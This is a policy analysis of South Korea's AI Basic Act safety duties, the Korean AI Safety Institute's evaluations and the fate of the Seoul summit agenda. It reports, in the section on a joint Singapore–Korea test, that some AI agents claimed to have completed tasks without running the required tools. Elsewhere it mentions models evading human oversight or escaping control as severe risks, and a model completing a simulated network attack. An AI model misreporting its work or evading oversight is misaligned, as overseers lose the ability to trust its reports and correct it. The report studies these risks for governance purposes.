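Article 32 gives the developer two main duties. It must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, and it must run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. The developer then submits the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT.

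MSIT issued guidelines on the day the Act took effect, and Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Information and Communication Technology adopted guidelines* describes them as a reference to help companies comply. They cover who is responsible, how to evaluate foreseeable risks, and how to escalate an incident inside the company and report it outside. The binding instrument is a ministerial notice, and MSIT was still consulting on a draft in August 2026, seven months after the Act took effect.

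The drafts have changed along the way. In September 2025, as Baker Botts reported, MSIT proposed that a developer should file its first results within three months of confirmation that the law covered its model, and then every year. It would have a month to report a significant change or a new risk, and seven days to report a serious incident. By August 2026 the incident rules had become much tighter. A developer would have to:

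- tell MSIT that an incident had occurred within 24 hours of learning of it;
- describe its initial response within seven days of that first report;
- report the cause, the scale of harm and a plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days.

The draft defines an incident as a case in which a malfunction or something similar causes a risk to be "actually realized" or seriously harms public safety. This leaves a gap in coverage of the severe risks ministers described in Seoul. A model that escaped its developer's control in a test but hurt nobody would arguably not count, because no risk to life or rights had yet been realized. It is also unclear whether misuse counts. A model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, although MSIT could treat the failure of its safeguards as a malfunction.

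Foreign developers have the same duties when their conduct affects the Korean market. A company with no address in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any of three thresholds: 1 trillion won in total revenue (about $660 million), 10 billion won in revenue from AI services, or an average of one million daily Korean users. The representative's duties include helping to submit the results under Article 32. The largest American developers would easily pass at least one of these thresholds, so the ministry should have a local contact for each of them.

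### Penalties and the grace period

The penalties for breaching the safety duty are light. Shin & Kim's *National Assembly passes the AI Basic Act* (2024) explains that MSIT may investigate suspected breaches and order a company to stop or correct any it finds. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. There is no direct fine for failing to assess a model or for submitting a poor report. California's law on frontier models, by comparison, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

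A fine of this size is trivial for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model. An official order might still have some effect, because it could damage a company's reputation and its chances of winning public contracts. A foreign developer that defied one would also antagonize a government it wants as a customer.

MSIT has also announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally not investigate or fine companies except in serious cases, such as loss of life or human rights violations. The ministry says companies need time to prepare, and a help desk answers their questions in the meantime. This argument is reasonable for the thousands of small firms that have to label AI-generated pictures, but it is weaker for Article 32, which covers a handful of very large developers, most of which already assess their models and publish frameworks.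 The exception for loss of life would also apply only after the kind of harm that Article 32 is meant to prevent.

No investigation, corrective order or fine under Article 32 has turned up, and there is no public sign that a developer has submitted results. Submissions go to the minister, so they could well exist without public knowledge.

### The law against the Commitments

| Commitment | Position under Article 32 | Binding? |
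|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on severe risks | Results go to the minister, with no duty to publish | No |
| I. Assess risks across the life cycle | Developers must identify and assess risks at every stage; no duty to use outside evaluators | Mostly |
| II. Set thresholds for intolerable risk | The computing line only selects the models | No |
| III. Explain mitigations, including security of weights | Developers must reduce risks and report how; no specific rule on weights | Partly |
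| IV. Say what happens at a threshold, including a halt | None; MSIT can order a company to stop a breach of the law | No |
| V. Keep investing and follow new science | No duty on companies, though the state funds research | No |
| VI. Assign roles and internal accountability | Developers must run a risk management system | Partly |
| VII. Report publicly, and share more with the home government | Reporting to the South Korean government is compulsory, including for foreign companies | Only towards government |
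| VIII. Explain the role of outsiders | None | No |

The law made the procedural promises binding but left out the ones that would stop a company from doing what it wanted. A developer could find that its model gives real help with biological weapons, reduce the risk somewhat, report this accurately to the minister and release the model anyway. The developer would have broken Clause IV if the remaining risk was above its own threshold, but it would have a good argument that it had complied with Article 32. MSIT could reply that such weak mitigation does not count, but neither the Act nor the decree sets a level to judge it against.

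The Assembly could have gone further, as foreign proposals did. A commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, compares the scope of Article 32 with SB 1047, a Californian bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. California's later, milder law, SB 53, dropped that rule but requires large developers to publish their frameworks. MSIT cited SB 53 as a precedent for the 10^26 figure but did not adopt its publication requirement.

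The Act goes beyond the Commitments on disclosure to governments. Clause VII of the Commitments lets a company decide what to share with its home government, and other governments get only what the public gets. Article 32 of the Act requires any covered developer that serves the Korean market to submit results to MSIT, wherever it is based and whether or not it signed the Commitments. South Korea can fairly say that its law now contains the kind of risk management framework that paragraph 1.2 of the Ministerial Statement describes.

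However, Article 32 does not apply to the two Korean signatories, Naver and Samsung, unless they have trained a model far larger than any Korean model with published figures. If they have not, their thresholds are still voluntary, as they were in May 2024.

### Too heavy or too light

Companies and campaigners have criticised the Act for opposite reasons. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry warned that it would make Korean AI less competitive. The civil society groups objected that safety duties would apply to far too few systems and that penalties would come too late. Min, a privacy lawyer who advises companies, reached a similar verdict in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

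For frontier models, the critics who find the law too light have the better evidence so far. Its compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, two further conditions narrow the set of models covered, and the fine is tiny. The higher threshold may not be a mistake, though, because a lower one would make MSIT review more models that pose no severe risk. The ministry has little experience of this work and might learn more from a few careful reports than from many routine ones.

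*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours lighter technology regulation, calls compute thresholds blunt. It would rather the government judged how systems perform than made companies file reports about process. DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 per cent as much compute as South Korea's threshold, yet on release it performed close to leading American models on many tests. As developers learn to get more out of each operation, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models.

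Campaigners could use the same fact to argue for a lower threshold. Both sides can agree that computing power is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. A sensible compromise would be to use computing power to decide which models get an initial review, and test results to decide what happens next. Article 32 provides for the first of these steps.

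Other industry complaints focus less on powerful models. CCIA (2025), an American technology trade association, asked MSIT to address serious concerns about the draft decree, most of which involved labelling, high-impact AI and impact assessments.

In its August 2026 filing on Article 32, BSA mainly asked MSIT to defer the notice. A working group that the ministry launched in March 2026 was still considering whether computing power is the right criterion and who should bear the duty, and BSA argued that companies might otherwise prepare for rules that MSIT would soon rewrite. This argument is weaker because the law is already in force. Deferring the notice would give developers little more certainty, since they would have a binding duty but no binding explanation of how to fulfil it.

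BSA has a stronger point about companies that modify someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, just below the 10^26 threshold, and another company's further training adds 6 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. If MSIT regards the modification as substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company takes on the full duty, including for the original training, which it did not carry out and cannot inspect. The original developer has no duty under Article 32, although it did 94 per cent of the training computation.

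BSA would limit the second company's responsibility to the risks from its own changes. That is fairer to the company, but it would leave nobody responsible for the rest of the model. MSIT could fix this by requiring the original developer to hand over its evaluation results, or by lowering the threshold for developers who supply models for others to build on.

BSA argued that the 24-hour deadline for incident reports is too short and that the definitions are too loose. Fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and honour, so a company might be unsure whether a chatbot's false statement about someone counts as an incident. BSA also warned that companies might assess fewer risks in order to have less to report. The EU generally allows 15 days for serious incidents, with shorter limits for the worst. California also allows 15 days, but requires a report within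 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Clearer definitions would help, but the case for a slower first report is weaker, because MSIT asks only for notice of the incident in the first 24 hours, and a government can do little about a dangerous model it learns of two weeks later.

### Revisions during 2026

Calls to amend the Act began before it took effect, Financial News (2026) reported in January, but the Assembly had already amended it. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes amendments passed on 30 December 2025, some of which took effect with the Act and the rest in July 2026. The amendments reorganised the presidential AI council, encouraged public bodies to buy AI products and widened support for people with poor access to AI. The official table of contents from the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) lists new articles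 on AI research institutes and on help with the cost of AI services. The amendments mainly promoted AI, and no change to the safety duty in Article 32 has been found.

In June 2026 Seoul's Seocho district held a forum to help local companies comply with the Act. An official from the state's safety institute presented the safety guidelines to 125 people, including startup founders, other company representatives and civil servants (Herald Business, 2026). Startups may find the methods useful, but very few could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

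In August MSIT completed a set of national AI ethics principles, which Article 27 of the Act provides for. *정부, 'AI 윤리원칙' 제정…인간중심성·안전성·신뢰성 등 7대 원칙 제시* (정, 2026) lists safety among the seven principles, which address users and government as well as developers. The next month Seoul Shinmun reported that the government was revising its guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the paper that responsible development mattered more than slowing down.

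The most relevant step for frontier models came on 30 September, when MSIT announced a working group of about 25 people from Korean and foreign AI companies, public bodies and research. The group would start in October and help write a master plan for AI safety by December (김, 2026, *정부, AI 안전 종합계획 마련…12월 수립 목표*). No published plan could be found as of early December 2026. Through the plan, the government could ask developers to set thresholds and publish frameworks without waiting for the Assembly, but serious penalties for not doing so would require an amendment to the Act.

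## What the Korean AI Safety Institute has done

The Korean AI Safety Institute (Korea AISI) is the clearest example of South Korea keeping a promise it made at the summit. President Yoon announced the institute on the first day, it opened six months later, and by April 2026 it had tested 42 AI models. However, it cannot make developers hand over their models, and as of August 2026 it had never tested a model before its release. The institute works on the severe risks that ministers described in Seoul, but its published results are mostly about more ordinary failures.

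### From the summit to Pangyo

The annex to the Seoul Declaration, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), covers cooperation between safety institutes. In it, ten countries and the European Union stated an ambition to build an international network and listed steps that "may" help, such as sharing information about what models can do, monitoring incidents, creating evaluations and datasets together, and pooling technical resources. They praised governments that had set up safety institutes, but the annex did not commit South Korea or any other signatory to founding one.

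Yoon went further in his opening remarks that evening and said South Korea would found an institute and join the network, according to Asia Economy's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year*. He had not mentioned the plan in public before. An official in his office told the newspaper that the government wanted a national research body within the year but was still discussing where to put it and how to pay for it.

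The same official traced the idea to an AI and semiconductor initiative of 9 April 2024, six weeks before the summit. That initiative served the government's top-three goal, and safety was one of its nine technical tasks. The summit gave the institute a public deadline and an international role, but the plan had begun partly as industrial policy.

MSIT opened the institute on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul, with Kim Myung-joo as its first director. According to Asia Economy's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub*, the institute's job was to respond to risks from AI's technical limits, misuse and loss of control. On the same day, 24 companies, universities and research bodies signed a memorandum to form a consortium with the institute. They planned to develop and test safety frameworks, study international rules and cooperate on technology.

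### Legal basis, staff and money

The institute existed for over a year before it had a basis in law. Article 12 of the AI Basic Act now provides one, and slides that Kim presented in 2025 quote the article. The institute's tasks are to:

1. define and analyse risks to AI safety;
2. research safety policy;
3. research criteria and methods for evaluating safety;
4. research safety technology and standards;
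5. cooperate with foreign and international bodies;
6. support the safety duties in Article 32.

None of these tasks gives the institute authority over a company. Even the third covers only research into how to evaluate models and gives it no right to examine them. The sixth could become more important over time, because someone with technical knowledge has to read the results that developers submit under Article 32.

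Article 12 of the Act allows the minister to run an institute but does not require it, so a later minister could presumably close it without changing the law. The OECD nevertheless lists the institute among the bodies that the Act establishes. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state research laboratory under MSIT, the ministry that also promotes Korean AI.

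No official headcount or annual budget for the institute has been found. About 30 of its researchers attended a workshop in January 2026, which gives a rough minimum for its size. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) is the only source found on its budget, and it reports that Kim expected a sharp increase in 2026. Kim planned to spend the increase on more testing capacity and on partnerships with groups such as Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data and evaluates models. The size of the expected increase can't be determined without a starting figure.

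Kim told ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that fixed questions are no longer enough to test AI agents, and that evaluators have to watch the agents use tools to finish a task. Such tests take longer, and the institute has to repeat them, so they need more computing power and more money.

### Testing by consent

In the same interview, Kim said the institute still had to solve the problem of access to models. A company does not invite the institute in just because it wants to run a test, he said, and getting access before release would take both diplomacy and rule changes. He also said the institute's role is to supply evidence, not to approve or stop releases. Companies and the government decide what to do with that evidence.

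How much this limits the institute depends on the model. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, whose developer publishes its parameters. The institute can usually access a released closed model through the same paid service as other customers. But only the developer can provide an unreleased model or a version with its safeguards switched off. Testers of severe risks need both, because a warning after release may come too late and refusals can hide what a model can do.

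Kim's slides show how an evaluation is meant to run. The institute tests a model against individual risks, using its own datasets and tools, and signs a confidentiality agreement when a company supplies private material. Experts and automated systems then combine the results into a report, which may be public or private. A quick assessment comes first and a fuller one later. The process ends with a recommendation to the developer.

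In August 2026, Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that none of the institute's 42 evaluations had taken place before release, citing figures MSIT gave the Korean newspaper. It also reported that South Korea had no legal channel for receiving a model early. In the US, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI were taking part in pre-release testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the White House had just discussed giving government testers up to 30 days with the riskiest closed models.

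Before OpenAI released one of its models, Britain's institute had tested it on a simulated company network. In two of ten attempts, the model completed a 32-stage attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The ministry defended its record by saying that governments rarely publish test results for commercial models. By its count, Britain had done so only twice, both times with the United States, and Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia never had. South Korea had published results for one model, made by the internet company Kakao. But Money Today had asked about testing before release, not about publishing results afterwards. The British count also seems inconsistent with the OpenAI test mentioned in the same article. The ministry did not answer when the newspaper asked whether South Korea would introduce pre-release testing.

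The lack of legal powers explains only part of the gap. The American plan also relied on companies agreeing to take part, and Britain got early access to an OpenAI model without being OpenAI's home government. South Korea has tried negotiation too. In 2026 MSIT signed memoranda with Google DeepMind in April and Anthropic in June, and the institute signed its own with OpenAI in June. The terms that 이 reported were these:

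- Google DeepMind: discussions on safety frameworks and testing methods.
- OpenAI: shared methods and benchmarks for high-risk fields, and joint tests for safety and false information using the institute's Korean-language data.
- Anthropic: red-teaming of autonomous agents, tests of misuse in Korean, and exchange of information on cyber threats.

MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026) likewise describes the OpenAI agreement as an exchange of knowledge and technical information. Neither account mentions access to unreleased models. The memoranda may lead to such access, since a developer is more likely to trust testers it has worked with, but five months later Kim was still describing it as a goal.

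The government has more leverage over Korean developers because it pays some of them. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the institute had carried out safety evaluations for the national foundation model project, though the published marking scheme for the project's second round gave safety no separate score. No results from those evaluations have been found.

Kim also mentioned assessments for Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI to use. Assessing a service before it starts is different from testing a model before its developer releases it. This difference probably explains how Kim could present early testing as an achievement three months after the ministry had reported no pre-release evaluations.

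### The evaluations

In May 2026 the institute published a list of 42 Korean and foreign models that it had tested between January 2025 and April 2026. The list gives the subjects of the tests but no scores. The institute averaged between two and three models a month, which for its apparent size suggests that many of the evaluations were runs of standard benchmarks rather than long investigations.

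The first result for a named model came out in December 2025. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reported that Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5, a model that handles images as well as text, had scored higher on several safety benchmarks than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral AI's Mistral 0.3. The institute ran the evaluation with the Telecommunications Technology Association. The comparison was a reasonable first check, but both foreign models dated from mid-2024, so it showed little about how Kanana compared with other models on the market in December 2025.

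The institute's most detailed published work is a joint test with its counterpart in Singapore. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) first described the test, which examined whether AI agents would leak sensitive data while carrying out innocent requests. Nobody tried to trick the agents, which received 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer support, software operations and office work.

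The institutes used the same scenarios but built separate testing systems. In each, a language model played the part of the user, and the agent worked through the task by alternating between reasoning and using tools. The testers looked for five kinds of failure:

- not recognising that data is sensitive;
- misjudging who will see it;
- breaking a stated policy;
- using more data than the task needs;
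- going beyond the limits of its access.

An agent that summarises a complaint for an outside supplier, for instance, might fail by leaving in the customer's phone number.

The results showed that agents skilled at a task were not always careful with data. They also included many cases in which an agent's actions did not match its apparent understanding. Some agents claimed to have finished a task without ever running the tool it required. This matters beyond privacy because people who supervise agents often rely on the agents' own reports. The institutes released the full report in June 2026 but replaced the models' names with letters, so a company choosing an agent could not use it to compare products.

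### The international network

The network that leaders proposed in Seoul held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, a week before Korea AISI opened. Its ten members include Kenya, which had not signed the Statement of Intent. Germany and Italy signed the statement but are not members. Korea AISI's slides about the network describe its first two joint tests.

The first, led by the United States, Britain, Singapore and Japan, ran Llama 3.1 through standard tests of school mathematics, reading comprehension and general knowledge. It showed that institutes could test one model in several languages but needed to align their methods. The second used Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 and covered harmful answers in ten languages, along with skill at cyberattacks. The testers found that grading was partly subjective, translations were imperfect and automatic scoring had limits.

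South Korea also took part in a third exercise, on AI agents. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

This work closely follows paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement, and South Korea is well suited to do it. Kim told ZDNet Korea that the same model can get different safety results in Korean and in English, so a good score abroad does not establish how the model will behave in Korea. But these exercises were mainly meant to improve the tests, and they give little information about whether any particular model is dangerous.

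In 2025, Britain and the United States both took the word "safety" out of their institutes' names, and the network had no settled leadership for several months after the Paris summit. After a meeting in Canada, Kim said that members had agreed to keep cooperating and that Britain would take over the lead from the United States after November (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). Some members had also blocked a proposal to rename the network, but according to Japan AISI, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in February 2026.

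Korea AISI has also added bilateral arrangements. In October 2026, it held its first joint technical workshop with the Japanese institute, with 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean side presented its policy research and its methods for red-teaming multimodal models.

### Severe risks and everyday harms

The institute's account of its mandate reflects the Ministerial Statement more clearly than anything else from a Korean public body. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* cites AI that helps with chemical or biological weapons and AI that escapes human oversight as examples of risks that need attention at national level. Its descriptions of both closely match the wording of paragraphs 1.3 and 1.4 of the statement, although the institute attributes them only to "global discussions".

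The institute works on weapons risks from AI, but this work is hard to judge from outside. In January 2026 the US State Department convened a four-day workshop at the institute on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) lists 11 American participants, including officials from the department and CAISI and researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. They discussed how AI could spread dangerous knowledge, focusing on biology, and how to red-team models for this risk. The Korean researchers presented software that automatically writes test questions about such weapons, as well as tests of agents in closed-off environments. The Americans also visited South Korea's Agency for Defense Development.

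The institute has also been building a "risk map". In Kim's slides, the map locates the cause of each risk by combining three things:

- who or what causes it: an ordinary person, a malicious person, AI used as a tool, or AI acting on its own;
- the stage at which it arises, from design to use;
- the gap that allows it, whether in policy, society, technology or industry.

A second part links the risk to the area of life it would damage and to the ministry that should respond. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, began discussing the map with the institute in July 2025. In *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025), IST said it expected the map to appear soon, and the two organizations planned further work on risks to national security. No published version has turned up. The map could be useful for deciding which ministry acts in an emergency, but it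 would not establish how much risk is intolerable, which ministers had hoped to work out after Seoul.

In October 2025 Kim told Yoo that the world's leading safety institutes were shifting their focus from theoretical threats posed by foundation models to security risks from malicious use. Of the two severe risks, help with biological weapons is a form of malicious use and so remains a priority, while a model that evades human control is closer to what Kim called theoretical. By November 2026 his emphasis had changed. He told ZDNet Korea that the country must also prepare for harm that AI causes while working on its own, and that people will need a second AI to monitor what agents do. His examples were deleted files and unwanted payments, which are much less serious than a model deceiving its developers, but some of the same safeguards apply to both.

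| Area | Work by the institute or with its partners | Results in public |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Workshops with US laboratories; automatic writing of test questions | None found |
| Evading human oversight | Tests of agents in closed-off environments | None found |
| Cyberattacks | Tests of models' hacking skills; exercises in the international network | Mostly lessons about method |
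| Leaks of sensitive data | Joint test with Singapore | Detailed report, models unnamed |
| Harmful or false content and general safety | Kanana evaluation; multilingual tests; plans with OpenAI | Kanana's results; lessons about method |

The institute's research is therefore better balanced than its publications. It has a fair reason for withholding some results, because detailed findings on biological weapons could help people who want to make them. But a government can publish a meaningful finding without giving instructions, as Britain did with its success rate for the simulated network attack. Korea AISI could similarly report whether a model gave a novice real help, and leave out the questions and answers.

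It is also unclear whether the institute has tested the strongest models of 2026, or how they performed. Its list stops in April. A Korean reporter who visited in the autumn, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, wrote that it was testing the latest Korean and foreign models for cybersecurity and national security risks and for autonomous behaviour by agents. No result for a named leading American model has been found.

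### Guides, reports and the Seoul forum

Much of the institute's output is explanatory. In March 2026 it published the official Korean version of the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, more than a year after the original came out, with some Korean cases from members of the consortium (Korea AISI, *2025년 국제 인공지능 안전 보고서 한국어 버전 공개*, 2026). Kim announced that the next edition will have 26 Korean cases (KDI, *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held*, 2026).

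The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast based on the links between keywords in news coverage. In the fifth, from September 2026, "AISI" ranked first on all three measures of importance and "Anthropic" second. Korea AISI warned that the ranking partly reflects which news it chooses to monitor. The forecast measures media attention, not how likely or severe any risk is.

Korea AISI's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) is more practical. It guides Korean companies through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but developers that ignore it may find it harder to prove they have met their duties under the EU's AI Act. No similar guide to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments has turned up, even though Korean companies signed those commitments.

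The institute and ETRI organised a forum in Seoul on 7 and 8 July 2026, hosted by MSIT. Korea AISI's *Seoul Forum on AI Safety & Security (SFASS)* (2026) describes it as the institute's second international conference and lists Microsoft, Google, the Korean security company AIM Intelligence, the benchmarking group MLCommons and the Future of Life Institute as partners. The programme covered standards, governance, AI agents and practical red-teaming. Naver presented its revised safety framework on the second day.

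The forum would have been a natural place to ask why Naver had removed its regular reviews for loss of control, but no record has turned up of anyone asking. Nor has any record turned up of the institute reviewing Naver's or Samsung's framework. In October 2026 Newsway described Naver as extending its own safety management across its services, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind were bringing in outside evaluation. The institute may have advised Naver or Samsung privately, since its procedures allow for confidentiality. It also had contacts who could have helped with a public review. Kim's slides show METR and SaferAI in its international network, and both had already analysed Naver's framework.

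### A partner for industry

At the opening, Kim called the institute a collaborative institution that would help Korean companies reduce risks holding back their global competitiveness, and he has never presented it as a regulator. Korea AISI's *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* still lists helping those companies compete and expand abroad among the institute's aims, and its *AI Safety Policy* lists a consulting service alongside the institute's work on national security. Kim's slides also give the institute a second name, the "AI Sherpa Institute", after the guides who help climbers up a mountain.

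He wants foreign governments to recognise Korean test results, so that companies don't have to repeat similar tests in every market. He has asked the government for an isolated facility where Korean companies can test AI without endangering other systems. Because the institute cannot carry out every evaluation itself, he wants private firms to specialise in different fields and the institute to help them reach an international standard.

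This approach is defensible because an institute without powers achieves more by being useful, and a Korean startup with no safety team may gain more from a shared laboratory than from an inspector. Kim is also paying more attention to the public. In November 2026 the ministry and the institute recruited 80 volunteers to report AI errors and dangers, and a complaints website could open in early 2027.

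이 reported that some observers had questioned what the institute was achieving, largely because it released so little about its evaluations. People in the industry suspected that it withheld full results because they would have shown how far Korean models, including those in the state's own project, lagged behind foreign ones. That is an inference, but it is plausible because the institute belongs to the ministry that funds those models, and one of the institute's aims is to help their developers sell them.

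In June 2026 Kim promised to publish future evaluations unless the company refuses, but this only partly addresses the problem. Companies have every reason to allow publication of good results and refuse it for bad ones. If they do, the public record will make Korean models look safer than they are, even if every published figure is correct. The one named result so far, Kanana's, was favourable. The institute could reduce the problem without new powers by listing each evaluation it completes and naming the companies that refused publication.

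## What became of the Seoul agenda at later international meetings

No government, including South Korea's, appears to have put forward a proposal on severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit. Britain, the OECD and a few research groups did most of the recorded work on the subject. There is no record that France or India, the next two hosts, asked companies whether they had met their deadline for safety frameworks. In 2024 and 2025, South Korea led three other international meetings that dealt with AI, and used them to address military AI, peace and security, and economic growth.

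### Two ministers, two lists of next steps

The co-hosts described the follow-up differently from the start. In the UK government's press release at the close of the summit, Michelle Donelan said countries would work together to set the thresholds at which risks become severe, and that Britain would "continue to play the leading role" in those discussions. In the same release, Lee Jong-ho said the summit's achievement was to establish safety, innovation and inclusion as the goals of AI governance. His next steps were cooperation among safety institutes and sharing South Korea's experience with low-power AI chips, which would limit AI's energy use. He did not mention thresholds or the company frameworks.

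The chips fit the AI Seoul Summit's agenda, which included a ministerial session on sustainability. In the summit's closing text, ministers thanked South Korea and the United Kingdom for chairing that session and the one on safety. Lee's list, though only a few sentences in a press release, turned out to be a fairly accurate forecast of what the ministry would do. South Korea did work with other safety institutes, while work on thresholds continued elsewhere.

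### The work on thresholds

| Date | Event | Organisers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2024 | Public consultation | OECD and partner organisations | Comments from 45 participants |
| September to October 2024 | Expert survey | OECD, Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford researchers | 166 experts' views on 98 statements |
| 14 November 2024 | Meeting of an OECD expert group | OECD | Preliminary survey results, and doubts about thresholds |
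| 21–22 November 2024 | Conference on company frameworks, near San Francisco | British AI Safety Institute, Centre for the Governance of AI | Discussion between companies and researchers |
| February 2025 | Expert session at the Paris summit | British AI Security Institute (the same body, renamed), OECD | A list of open questions |
| August 2025 | Publication of the survey | The survey's organisers | Findings, six months after Paris |

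The OECD was the first to act. Its secretariat cited the Seoul promises as one reason for its *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*. South Korea supported this work in the weak sense that every OECD member did, but no record has turned up of the country proposing, chairing or specially funding any part of it.

By November, some experts were questioning when a threshold is the right tool, according to the OECD (2025) summary of their meeting. A speed limit makes sense because danger rises considerably above a certain speed, but AI risk may not always follow that pattern. Some also wanted to distinguish how much risk society will tolerate, which is a value judgement, from how much risk a given model poses, which has to be measured, because the word "threshold" conflates the two.

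One project suggested for 2025 would have looked for technically achievable and politically feasible "red lines" in high-risk industries. Participants settled instead on writing scenarios of how AI might develop. Three months before the date ministers had set, the expert group closest to the subject was therefore leaning towards other work. The meeting took place under the Chatham House Rule, which keeps speakers anonymous, so a Korean delegate could have argued for thresholds without being publicly identified.

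The most substantial product of the effort is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), in which experts rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Several results bear directly on choices that companies made in Seoul and that South Korea later made in its AI Basic Act.

| Statement | Average rating | The Commitments and the AI Basic Act |
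|---|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | +1.56 | Commitments: outsiders may advise, but the company judges |
| Thresholds should be enforceable | +1.46 | Commitments: no. Act: its computing threshold triggers a legal duty, with a small fine |
| A company that cannot make a dangerous capability safe enough should pause | +0.83 | Commitments: yes. Act: no such duty |
| There should be a single threshold for training compute | −0.53 | Act: yes, at 10^26 operations |
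| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 | Commitments: largely yes, after outside input |

The statement in the last row received the lowest rating of all 98, and it comes close to describing how Clause II works. The experts viewed the idea behind Article 32 more favourably. They widely agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a model is too dangerous, but many accepted using it to pick models for closer study, as the Korean law does. Private-sector respondents leaned slightly against even that use (−0.17), while the rest were in favour (+0.79).

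These figures have limitations. About two-thirds of the respondents who gave a country were in the United States, Britain, France or Canada. The researchers invited from outside the OECD's network included at least one affiliated with KAIST, a Korean science university, but Schuett and colleagues do not give a separate figure for South Korea. They also acknowledge that asking about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable.

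It was also not the set of proposals ministers had planned. Schuett and colleagues offered their findings as evidence for policymakers without recommending a particular policy.

### What reached Paris

The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the session that its AI unit and the British institute held during the Paris summit. Participants included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, Google DeepMind, Meta, SaferAI and the EU's AI Office. The account names no Korean participant.

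The model for a precise threshold was aviation, where American regulators require that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing stay below one in a billion per flight hour. Some participants doubted that anyone could calculate such a number for AI, because the systems are new, change constantly and have many uses. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when engineers began to discuss thresholds for it.

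Ministers had hoped, nine months before the Paris discussions, to have proposals ready in time for them. The organisers wrote afterwards that the discussions had "started this urgent process". They ended with open questions about measurement, coordination and what should happen after a model crosses a threshold, and invited replies to an address at the British technology ministry.

In *AI risk thresholds*, a paper written for the Paris summit, the think tank Centre for Future Generations urged governments to adopt interim thresholds and revise them as the science improved. It argued that reasonable but imperfect limits would protect the public better than waiting. No government is on record as having taken up the proposal.

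The science is difficult, which partly excuses all of these governments, including South Korea's. In the survey, experts agreed that reliable ways to estimate risk do not yet exist (+1.23), and they were evenly split on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically block a model's release. That is a good reason not to publish a figure like aviation's one in a billion, but a weaker reason to publish nothing. A government could have offered a draft in words, since ministers in Seoul had already named two kinds of dangerous capability and several companies were writing thresholds for them.

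The leaders' statement from Paris does not mention thresholds. Transformer's commentary *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* argued that the summit had ignored Seoul's promises entirely. That is slightly overstated, given the expert session, but it is accurate for the text that governments adopted.

South Korea signed that text. Britain and the United States did not, and the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. The Korean signature proves little by itself, because Japan, Germany, Canada and many others that had planned threshold proposals in Seoul also signed. But South Korea passed up an obvious chance to object, and no record has been found that it sought a sentence on thresholds during the drafting.

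### The companies' deadline

Of the two hosts, only Britain is known to have tried to prepare companies for the deadline. In September 2024, the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* announced the San Francisco conference, where signatories would discuss their frameworks with researchers. Peter Kyle, who had succeeded Donelan, said the conference showed Britain's ambition to advance a shared global mission.

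The UK AISI's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* reproduces the questions sent to about 100 invited participants. These questions follow the Commitments almost clause by clause. They include how companies define their thresholds, who should set those thresholds, how a company should protect its model weights, and what it should tell only to governments.

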